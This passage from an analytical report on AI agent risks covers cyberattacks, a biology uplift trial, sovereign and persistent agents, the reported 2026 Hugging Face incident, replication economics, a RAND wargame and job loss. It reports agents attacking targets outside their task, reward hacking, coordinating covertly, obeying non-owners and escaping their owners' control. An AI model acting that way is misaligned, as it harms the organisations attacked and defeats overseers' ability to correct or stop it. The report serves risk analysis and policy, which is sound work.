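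Delegating work to agents also makes computing power, rather than labour, the limit on attacks. Google considers the cost of good models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, and many attackers avoid it by stealing access. The hacktivist ran his campaign for a month on other people's access keys, so the victims paid for the computation and his activity looked like theirs. The need for models and computing power helps explain why the Russian-speaking criminal went after AI vendors. He attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased version of Claude, but he never reached it.

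### The institute's simulated network attack

Controlled tests show how often agents fail, which real cases rarely do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from initial scouting to full takeover. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all.

With equal computing budgets, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. With the larger computing budget used in that test, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

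When an attack has many steps, small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise an agent's chance of finishing it. If an agent had to pass 32 independent steps, each with probability p, it would finish the attack with probability p^32. That is 3% at 90% per step, 27% at 96%, and 72% at 99%. Real steps are not independent and agents can retry some of them, but the calculation shows how a model can go from almost never finishing to finishing often without a dramatic improvement in its skills.

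The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the agent, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result therefore applies best to small, poorly defended organisations, and less to a bank whose security staff would cut off an intruder halfway through. But an attacker with many targets can accept the 7 failures in 10, as long as they do not lead the police to him.

### Whether agents favour attackers

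Because defenders can use agents too, the risk depends on how quickly flaws are found compared with how quickly they are repaired everywhere. Finding a flaw is a single task, but repairing it requires the developer to write a fix and every owner of the software to install it.

Suppose a manufacturer publishes a fix, attackers need a days to work out how to exploit the flaw, and a clinic needs r days to install the fix. The clinic is exposed for

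r − a

days if r is larger than a, and not at all otherwise. If the clinic takes 30 days and the attackers take 20, it is exposed for 10. If agents cut the attackers' time to one day, it is exposed for 29. The manufacturer could write its fixes in a minute and the clinic would still be exposed for 29 days, because the delay is at the clinic. Systems like exploit_agent make this worse, because they use the fix itself to find the flaw.

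According to ynet, the number of flaws that attackers exploited nearly doubled between January and August 2026, and the zero-days among them reached a record 22 in August. This is consistent with attackers using agents, but the counts also rise when defenders get better at noticing attacks, and the increase may have other causes.

Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, thinks the attackers' advantage is temporary. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and its developer can search it with agents before anyone else has a copy. If developers did this routinely, attackers would find fewer and fewer flaws in new software. Defenders have already had some success. In May 2026, Google found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks finding it early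 may have prevented this.

Kapoor's view is plausible for a large software company, but much less so for a regional water company with twenty-year-old control systems that nobody updates. Just Security points out that utilities, hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software already struggle with current security practice. More tools do not always help them. The maintainers of cURL, a free program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of flaws after people sent them many worthless ones written by AI.

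The two sides may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Attackers' advantage can be temporary and still last ten years, which could be longer than the transition period. The claim that agents will not make a catastrophe more likely before superintelligence depends on the weakest essential services catching up in time, and nobody has shown that they will. There is also little evidence that these services are about to collapse. Regular updates, strong passwords and separate networks still stop many attacks, whether people or agents carry them out.

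### How far this is from a catastrophe

Stolen data can ruin a company or expose a country's spies, but a country can recover from the theft fairly quickly. In nearly all of these cases, the attackers wanted information or money, and none shut down a country's essential services. The closest hint of that came from hackers who had broken into an energy company and claimed they could control the electric vehicle chargers in customers' homes.

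The Just Security article sets the threshold for more serious attacks at a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", one that can independently carry out an operation that would now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. It says such agents could be technically feasible before 2030 if current trends continue, but cautions against relying on such projections. An attacker could then use many copies to attack a country's energy companies in parallel.

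An attack on many systems at once would be more dangerous than a fault that happens to affect them all, because the attacker can choose the moment. He could wait until he had access to a hundred power companies and then shut them all down on the coldest night of the year. However, a criminal who wants a ransom has little reason to do this, and a government would risk retaliation. Terrorists and governments at war are the most likely to want it. Delegating the work to agents matters most for terrorists, since few of them could hire a hundred good hackers, whereas governments have armed forces that develop their own cyber weapons.

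### Biology and the need for laboratory work

A biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, but it is much harder to delegate. An agent can break into a computer by itself, whereas someone has to do the laboratory work needed to produce a dangerous virus. Much of that skill comes from practice. Thus AI offers a would-be bioterrorist mainly advice, while it offers a hacker labour. (Cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments that customers order over the internet, could weaken this distinction.)

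AI models already do well on written tests of laboratory virology. In the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems in their own specialities. The test did not measure whether the model could help someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in a randomised trial, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The investigators did not know who was in which group.

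Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though this gap could be due to chance. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

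The trial is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. But only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate by AI. The interval covers anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. The result is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable, or about people who have months to practise.

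AI companies have been more cautious than the trial alone would suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI each set a lower threshold for models that could substantially help people with basic training to make known biological weapons, and a higher one for models that could give experts much more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic applied the safeguards for its lower threshold to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent that July. Both called this a precaution, because they had not shown that the models could give novices this much help but could not rule it out.

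In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons. It had also strengthened the restrictions on such research in its latest models, according to an AP report carried by WDBO. Research that could lead to such weapons covers a wide range of work, much of which also serves medicine. The statement shows that Anthropic takes the risk seriously, but not that anyone came close to making a weapon.

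Trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices. They already have the practical skills the trial participants lacked, and could delegate more of the planning and data analysis to an agent. There are far fewer of them, and very few would want to cause a pandemic. But one pandemic would be a catastrophe, whereas a hacker would probably have to disable many systems and keep them from recovering.

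## Agents that leave their instructions or their owners behind

OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. No criminal was involved, so screening customers for bad intentions would not have helped. The danger in such cases is loss of control, which means that the people responsible for an agent cannot reliably correct or stop it.

### Three degrees of lost control

Suppose a woman asks an agent to sell her furniture online. The agent exceeds its task if it does something she didn't ask for and would not have allowed, such as breaking into a rival seller's account to delete his listings. She can still switch it off when she finds out. The agent is persistent if it keeps running after it should have stopped, for example if it goes on offering furniture after she cancels the job. A sovereign agent obtains its own money and computing power and runs without an owner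 who can switch it off. The furniture agent would become sovereign if it kept the money from the sales, rented a server she didn't know about and moved there.

An agent that exceeds its task is not necessarily out of control. If its owner reads its log every evening, she loses control for a day at most. An off switch is of little use if she never checks the log, because she is unlikely to know when to use it.

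Ben Hayum of CNAS classifies these agents differently in a report on sovereign agents published in autumn 2026. According to the Romanian news site Digi24, he calls the agents that broke out of tests that summer "persistent" and agents that pursue their own survival indefinitely "sovereign". *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a summary that an AI agent wrote for a blog, adds that Hayum's persistent agents have escaped human control but still have a fixed goal they can complete.

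In *On the Loose*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball distinguishes "rogue" agents from "sovereign" ones. OpenAI's agents went rogue because they attacked Hugging Face without any person's knowledge or approval. They were not sovereign, because the model's weights (the numbers that make up a neural network) stayed on OpenAI's computers, where someone could have shut it down. The agents did not try to copy themselves or find other computers. An agent that paid its own bills by translating manuals and broke no laws would be sovereign but not rogue.

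Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a man gives a trading agent $20,000 and dies without telling anyone about it. The agent keeps trading and paying for its server. At first it is only persistent, since it is spending his money. Once its profits cover the server bill, it has no owner and no sponsor, but the company that rents out the server could still stop it. The company has no reason to do so as long as the bill is paid. The agent becomes much harder to stop if it can move to another server when the company closes its account.

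### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

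Some agents refused. One described the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking", according to War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*. Others took steps they expected to end their own runs, so that the other agents could learn more about the program they thought was grading them.

Two conditions of the test limit what we can conclude from it. The agents were taking a hacking test, so they were supposed to break into computers, but they chose the wrong target. Sabin (2026) points out in *The agents that could take over the internet — or not* that OpenAI had also switched off its safety classifiers, the programs that screen a model's work for dangerous activity. The version that customers use would probably have run into more obstacles. However, classifiers only block what a model tries to do, and the test showed what these agents would try without them. AI companies need to run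 such tests, so capable models will again work without their usual safeguards.

Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could have done catastrophic damage. He describes the agents as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective".

OpenAI attributes much of the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. METR likewise concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition but still considers such software dangerous.

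Which description is right matters for predicting what agents will do elsewhere, though the break-in at Hugging Face was the same either way. If these agents were only trying to get a better score, they might behave well when they can tell that nobody is grading them. If training has given them a more general habit of removing obstacles to their goals, the same behaviour should also appear in ordinary work.

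Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, which began when a man asked his AI assistant to book a place in a sold-out fitness class. The task was minor, and he had not asked for a hack. The case is suggestive, but it is one anecdote, and millions of people use such assistants without anything similar coming to light.

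Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also found that their agents had attacked real organisations during security tests, according to Digi24. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three Anthropic models broke into three organisations in incidents going back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had configured these tests wrongly, and an agent in a badly configured test may not be able to tell a real company from a simulated one. These cases are therefore better evidence of careless testing than of misdirected aims, though the organisations were in no less danger.

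The UK AI Security Institute measured how often such behaviour occurs in a full simulation, where no real company could be harmed. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other organisations then install. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

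The older model may have tried to overstep as often as Astra and failed more, so the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% does not necessarily mean that Astra was more inclined to overstep. The rate of completed attacks is what matters to the people attacked, and it can rise with capability even if the agents' inclinations stay the same.

Agents can also exceed their tasks through clumsiness. *Agents of Chaos* presents eleven case studies in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, altered files, repeated actions in loops and used resources without limit. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email program to protect a secret, but did not properly check that the secret was gone.

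These incidents are strong evidence that capable agents sometimes exceed their tasks and that their makers can be slow to notice. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but nine days passed between the start of the attack and the discovery of who was behind it. The incidents provide much less evidence about persistence, because no agent involved is known to have resisted being shut down, and a company that found one misbehaving could shut it down.

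### Agents that keep running

An agent can keep running without resisting its owner if it is stuck in a loop that nobody is watching or if its owner has forgotten it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers what happens to agents when the people they work for die. It focuses on agents that run on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together so that no single company controls it.

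Even the author of a program on a blockchain may be unable to withdraw it. Developers can now combine such programs with sealed hardware, which lets an agent create and keep its own passwords. The person who set up the agent then cannot read the passwords or sign for a payment in its place. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes such an agent as bankrupt rather than dead when it runs out of money. It stops, but anyone can revive it by sending it a little more.

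People build agents this way mostly to earn money. Spore.fun, a project that started in 2024, runs agents that have their own wallets and social-media accounts. The agents issue digital tokens to pay for their operation and produce successor agents. Some lines of agents survived and others died out.

*Sovereign Agents* (2026) explains that blockchain enthusiasts already call some AI agents sovereign because they hold their own cryptographic keys and can pay for their own computation. These agents may be less independent than the name suggests. An agent that relies on a commercial AI model depends on the company behind that model, which can close the account. An agent that uses an open model, whose weights anyone can download, avoids this problem but still needs someone to sell it computing power.

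### What a sovereign agent needs

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how an agent could become independent of its owner, and describes four levels. At level 1, a person supplies the agent's accounts and computing power, and can stop it by closing a program or cancelling a password. At level 2, the agent earns enough to cover its own costs but still runs in one place, so whoever controls that place can stop it. At level 3, it can start copies of itself elsewhere and pass on its keys and memory. At level 4, it can also change its own methods and code when a website bans it or it loses a source of income.

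To reach level 2, an agent must satisfy

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the income it can expect over some period. The costs on the right are for running the model, outside tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. The last of these is easy to overlook. An agent that fails at five jobs out of six has to pay for all six out of the income from one.

Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $24 a day. An agent with that income and that running cost would make a profit of about $5 a day. This estimate is very rough because the figures come from different systems, all other costs are left out, and the income is a claim that the agent's builder made on LinkedIn. It still suggests that agents may not be very far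 from breaking even.

Staying solvent for a year is harder for an agent than earning $200 in a good week. Small errors build up over long jobs, and an agent that rewrites its own methods can break something that used to work. Most existing self-funding agents depend on a single source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies. Qu and colleagues accept that these problems explain why no fully self-sovereign agents exist yet, but argue that a profit in one narrow line of work, or for part of the year, could be enough for an agent to support itself.

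Definitions of a sovereign agent also differ on whether it must be able to change its goals. Qu and colleagues study agents that keep the goal their developer gave them, such as earning money, and change only the means. Hayum, if Hermes summarises him correctly, requires even the most basic sovereign agent to be able to keep itself running and change its own directives. An agent that covered its running costs for ten years by writing advertisements might be unable to change its directives. It would still have no owner who could switch it off, so changing goals are better treated as an additional danger than as part of the definition.

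According to Digi24, Hayum sees several ways for an agent to become sovereign. Someone could tell it to survive. It could receive a task so long or difficult that it never ends, or work out that staying in operation is the best way to complete its task. For example, an agent that has to maintain a website for twenty years cannot do so if it runs out of money in the second year. An agent could reach this conclusion without being conscious or fearing death.

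People have already tried to build such agents. Conway's developers, who launched the platform in February 2026, claimed to have created AI that could earn its own existence, reproduce and evolve without human help. Hayum notes that agents' abilities were limited at the time but have advanced considerably since. Ball has met people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release swarms of sovereign agents, either as a kind of performance art or because they are convinced that mere computation cannot be dangerous.

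### How fast copies could multiply

Qu and colleagues argue that a population of agents survives if it starts new copies faster than people shut the old ones down. A simple model with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Let each copy earn r dollars a day and cost c dollars a day to run, and let a new copy cost k dollars to start. If people shut down a share d of the copies each day, the population grows at a daily rate of

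g = (r − c) / k − d

Suppose a copy of an AI agent earns $60 a day, costs $50 to run and needs $100 to start another. Its $10 daily profit pays for 0.1 new copies a day. If people shut down 10% of the copies daily, the population stays the same size. At 5%, it grows by 5% a day and doubles in about two weeks. At 15%, it shrinks by 5% a day and halves in about the same time.

The agents' thin profit makes the result very sensitive to prices:

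| Change to the example | New copies per copy per day | Shut down per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 5% | Doubles in 14 days |
| Faster shutdown | 0.10 | 15% | Halves in 14 days |
| Income falls to $55 | 0.05 | 5% | Stays the same |
| Running cost falls to $45 | 0.15 | 5% | Doubles in 7 days |
| Starting a copy costs $200 | 0.05 | 5% | Stays the same |

An 8% fall in income is enough to stop the growth, and a 10% fall in running costs doubles it. Governments can therefore do more than hunt down copies. Identity checks on people who rent servers would make a new copy more expensive to start, and payment companies that refuse to serve agents without an owner would cut those agents' income. Hayum recommends stronger controls on identity and payments, and Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how software rents computers.

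Growth also depends on whether the copies share their money. The formula assumes that they pool their profits, so that ten copies can pay for a new one every day. If each copy has its own wallet, it must save for ten days first. When 5% of copies disappear each day, only about 60% last that long, and the savings of the rest are lost. The population then takes about 38 days to double instead of 14. But a court or a thief could stop all the copies from multiplying by emptying a shared wallet.

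Luck matters a good deal at the beginning. In the example, shutdowns are half as frequent as new copies. If both happen at random at those average rates, a single copy's line has a 50% chance of eventually dying out. With ten copies, the chance that all their lines die out is one in 1,024. Catching the first few copies therefore does far more to stop the spread than catching the same number later.

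No population could keep doubling like this for long. At 5% a day, one copy would become 54 million in a year, and the copies would together have to earn over $3 billion a day. Ball expects competition among agents to push down the price of ordinary online work until it barely covers their costs. In the example, growth stops when income per copy falls to $55 a day. With $1 million of suitable work a day, the population would level off at about 18,000 copies, which would be a nuisance to freelancers and probably to the police, but not a catastrophe.

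Crime could raise that ceiling, because it often pays better than honest work. Ball guesses that many sovereign agents will commit or assist crimes, including blackmail based on what they find in leaked or public data. Qu and colleagues expect that even an agent with a harmless purpose may drift towards fraud if fraud keeps earning more. Good training can make this less likely, but they don't think training can rule it out. Agents could also pay people to do physical tasks, which a website called RentaHuman already lets them do.

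### Whether anyone could prevent it

Companies might have little interest in building agents they cannot control. Qu and colleagues answer that developers often worry most about a platform suspending their agent's account, and that an agent not tied to one platform is a safer source of income. This argument is convincing for an agent that sends its profits to its developer, but less so for one that keeps its money, since such an agent would appeal mainly to hobbyists, ideologues and people who want to cause damage.

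Cloud companies and governments could also refuse to host such agents. Qu and colleagues reply that agents can spread over many companies and countries, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence". This is probably true, but prevalence matters a great deal. If controls shut agents down faster than they can multiply, a few may always exist somewhere without ever becoming numerous.

They argue that even rare agents could matter, as early computer viruses did. A virus, however, uses very little of its victims' computing power. A few dozen agents that each make $10 a day would have to get into something important, such as widely used software, to do damage on a national scale.

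Ball believes that sovereign agents are inevitable, whatever the regulation. He thinks there is a plausible case for more open models, so that people can use them for defence. Hayum wants the United States to lead an international effort to limit the release of open models, and to make people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm. An escaped agent can run on an open model that no company can withdraw, but a hospital can also use an open model for cheap defence. On the present evidence, nobody can say which effect is larger. Both agree that people should prepare for prevention to fail.

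A population of agents could persist permanently without causing a catastrophe. In Hayum's worst case, as Digi24 describes it, the agents build decentralised infrastructure that nobody can trace, and the loss of control might then be irreversible. They could then attack essential services or train more capable successors. Each of these steps is much harder than paying for a server, and no one has observed any of them.

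### The prediction of an internet-wide botnet

A botnet is a network of computers that someone has secretly taken over, usually to send spam or flood websites with traffic. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and gave it as one reason to slow AI development.

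Amodei warns about what a swarm could do between March and September 2027, but he does not claim that one will do it. His warning depends on capabilities continuing to advance at their recent, faster pace and on agents remaining as badly aligned as those in the July incident. He does not explain how the takeover would work technically.

Several security experts told Sabin that they did not believe it. Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security company iVerify, said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm far-fetched and complained that such predictions don't explain how the concept would become reality.

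Others thought Amodei was right about the danger, if not about the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, said that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising just a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti added that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could be very disruptive. All these people work for companies that sell software or security, and Amodei's company sells AI, so they all have a commercial interest in the subject.

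One half of Amodei's prediction could come true without the other, because an attack could be enormously expensive without reaching most of the internet. NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage according to a White House estimate, but reached only a small fraction of the world's computers. An attack would still have to do tens of times more damage than NotPetya to cost hundreds of billions.

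The best technical objection, from Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, is about computing costs. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because the victims' machines do the work. A swarm of AI agents needs models and a great deal of computing power, which Lee calls "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company that provides it can watch the swarm and cut it off, and if it uses an open model, someone has to pay for the computers.

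Most home computers and routers could not run a capable model, which is a strong argument against a botnet with an AI agent on every machine. But agents could instead write ordinary malware and use it to control the machines. If 1,000 agents, each costing $50 a day, together managed a million infected devices, the total would be $50,000 a day, or five cents per device per day. A criminal group could afford that, at least for a while.

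The agents might not have to pay for computing at all. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense. An escaped agent could also steal computing time, as some human attackers already do. In the replication example, free computing would raise each copy's profit from $10 to $60 a day, and people would have to shut down more than 60% of the copies daily to stop the growth. But thieves usually lose access to stolen computing before long, because the victim sees the bill. An AI company can likewise cut off a swarm in its own data centre as soon as it identifies the swarm.

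So the cost of computing would not prevent a large attack, but it would make the attack harder to sustain. Suppose the agents have infected a million devices and someone cuts off the agents' computing power. The malware stays on the devices, but the agents can no longer adapt it when security companies learn to detect it. It is then an ordinary botnet, and defenders have dealt with many of those. But an attack that did most of its damage in the first two days would give defenders much less time.

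Amodei's prediction is therefore doubtful as he stated it. To take over the entire internet, a swarm would have to break into millions of differently protected networks, then withstand months of resistance from everyone who depends on them. A swarm that infects a very large number of poorly protected machines for a few days is much more plausible. The July incident offers some support for this, since hundreds of agents cooperated on an attack for three days before anyone knew whose they were.

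### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

The research organisation RAND has studied how the US government might respond to something worse. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of running the same scenario with four groups over two months from spring 2025. The fifty participants included policy analysts and current and former officials, some of whom had held senior posts. In two-hour sessions, they played the members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis.

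In the first half, a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, the attackers turn out to be AI agents that no one controls. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

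The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agents spread further, which the United States could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

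The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Players in every group doubted whether the government could shut down such machines on a large scale. They wanted to know which machines were most at risk and whether the government could switch off only those.

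Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. They put more hope in preparation, such as backup systems for essential services, secure communications, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. They also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly. Many noted that most of the people capable of this analysis are employed by private AI companies.

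The exercise is more useful as a test of plans than as a forecast, and officials and analysts largely agreed that the United States had no plan. RAND wrote the attack into the scenario, so the exercise is no evidence that such an attack is likely or even feasible. It also does not show what a real president would do, because the players had two hours, no preparation and nothing at stake.

The players' difficulty in identifying the attacker was realistic. In the scenario, they learn who it was after a week. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the July 2026 attack to trace it to its own agents, even though it had access to their records. A government trying to trace agents on rented servers in a dozen countries would have no such records, and it might have to decide whether to confront China or ask for its help before it knew who was responsible.

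## Loss of work faster than people can adapt

The agents in RAND's scenario obeyed nobody, but agents that do exactly what their owners want could also cause great harm by taking over paid work faster than people can find other jobs. Nobody has to intend this. A firm that replaces its bookkeepers with cheaper agents makes an ordinary business decision, but if thousands of firms do so within the same two years, the bookkeepers may have no jobs to move to.

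### Tasks, jobs and the demand for labour

An agent automates a task when it takes over work that people used to do, such as matching invoices to payments. A bookkeeper loses her job when her employer no longer needs her for the tasks that remain. A lasting fall in demand for human labour occurs when employers as a whole want fewer hours of human work at the same wages, and new kinds of work do not make up the difference.

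If agents take over 40% of the work at an accounting firm with ten staff, six people can serve the same clients. But if lower fees bring in two-thirds more clients, the firm needs all ten again and nobody loses a job. If the firm instead dismisses four people and a hospital hires them as administrators, they have lost their jobs but demand for labour has not fallen. It would have fallen permanently if the hospital, and everyone else who might have hired them, used agents for that work too.

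Firms can also shrink without dismissing anyone. If an accounting firm stops hiring graduates and doesn't replace staff who retire, nobody there loses a job, but graduates have fewer places to start. Most of the evidence of harm so far is about this decline in entry-level hiring.

### Why agents may differ from earlier machines

Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI may replace human thinking more generally than earlier technologies did, and change the economy much faster. Workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines could often move, sooner or later, to work the machines could not do. The power loom replaced weavers, for example, but it could not keep accounts or teach children. The same AI model can draft contracts, answer customers and write code, so a paralegal who retrains as a programmer may find that agents already do that work too. Businesses can also adopt AI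 faster because it is software. A mill owner had to buy looms and put up a building, whereas a law firm can open an account in an afternoon.

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20%. In a later, more guarded essay, he sees a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss whatever people do to prevent it.

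However, reorganising a firm takes more than opening an account. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, thinks pessimists confuse how fast AI improves with how fast businesses adopt it. Adoption of a new technology has usually followed an S-curve, starting slowly while the technology is expensive, speeding up as costs fall, and slowing again once the remaining firms have little to gain. Replacing office workers would also take far more computing power than AI uses now, which would push up the price of computing, and firms would keep people wherever they were cheaper. Flight (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, develops this point for the same firm and claims that the computing power a task needs grows with the square of its complexity.

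Limits on computing power may well protect the most complex jobs for a while, but they seem to offer little protection for routine office work, because Epoch AI found that AI was quickly getting cheaper. For now, agents' frequent mistakes probably protect more jobs than these limits do.

### Why speed matters

Suppose that each month a share s of the people with jobs lose them, and a share f of the unemployed find work. If u is the unemployment rate, it stops changing when the two flows are equal:

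s × (1 − u) = f × u, so u = s / (s + f)

The figures in this table are only illustrations.

| | Lose their job each month (s) | Find work each month (f) | Unemployment (u) | Average search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5% | 30% | 4.8% | 3.3 months |
| More job loss | 2.5% | 30% | 7.7% | 3.3 months |
| Slower hiring | 1.5% | 20% | 7.0% | 5 months |
| Both | 2.5% | 20% | 11.1% | 5 months |

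Agents could easily change both rates at once, because an agent that does a bookkeeper's job also fills the vacancies she would have applied for. If s and f jumped to the values in the last row, nine-tenths of the rise in unemployment would come within nine months.

Suppose that agents eliminate a tenth of all jobs. Over ten years, this would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the monthly rate of job loss and raise unemployment only from 4.8% to 5.0%. Over one year, unemployment would rise toward 7.2%, even if people found new work as easily as before. Finding work would probably be harder, because hundreds of thousands of people with the same skills would be looking at the same time. If the monthly job-finding rate, f, were 20%, unemployment would rise toward 10.4%.

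The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, part of the US central bank, uses this formula to track unemployment. Its *A Closer Look at the "Low-Hire, Low-Fire" Labor Market* (2026) reports that the result has had a correlation of 0.98 with the official unemployment rate since 2018. For early 2026, Trading Economics' *United States Chicago Fed Hiring Rate for Unemployed Workers* gives 2.07% for s and 45.42% for f, which makes unemployment about 4.4%. This f is higher than the one in the table partly because it includes people who stop looking for work, so the unemployment rate can fall even when they haven't found jobs.

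The unemployment rate rose by about a percentage point between early 2023 and February 2026. The Chicago Fed traces almost 80% of the rise to slower job finding and the rest to more people losing or leaving jobs. It does not attribute either change to AI, but the figures show that unemployment can rise without a wave of layoffs.

### The evidence in late 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most detailed US study. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could do, then compares the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

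Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. The gap came mostly from reduced hiring, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

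A gap of 19% does not mean that AI took 19% of young people's jobs, because the gap also widens when people find work in the other group of occupations. If a graduate becomes a nurse because no software company will hire her, she has a job, but she widens the gap twice by lowering employment in the group that includes software and raising it in the group that includes nursing.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of it opened around the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms or adjust for remote work. Employment also fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mostly use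 it to help with their own work. High interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, so AI is probably responsible for at least part of the gap.

AI may not have started the decline in hiring of young workers, though. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other studies that found similar effects in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of that year, too late to explain much of that year's decline.

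Researchers have found little evidence of job losses outside this age group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite studies by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues that found no widespread fall in jobs exposed to AI. Anthropic described its 2026 study as groundwork laid before meaningful effects had emerged. In February 2026, Citadel Securities noted that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier.

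AI use at work is widespread but mostly light. Surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that close to half of US workers use AI. Citadel Securities considers the number of people who use it for work every day a better sign of imminent job losses, and found this number "unexpectedly stable". Occasional use, such as polishing an email twice a week, doesn't replace a worker. However, these data predate the most capable agents of 2026, and a survey of people may miss agents that work without them.

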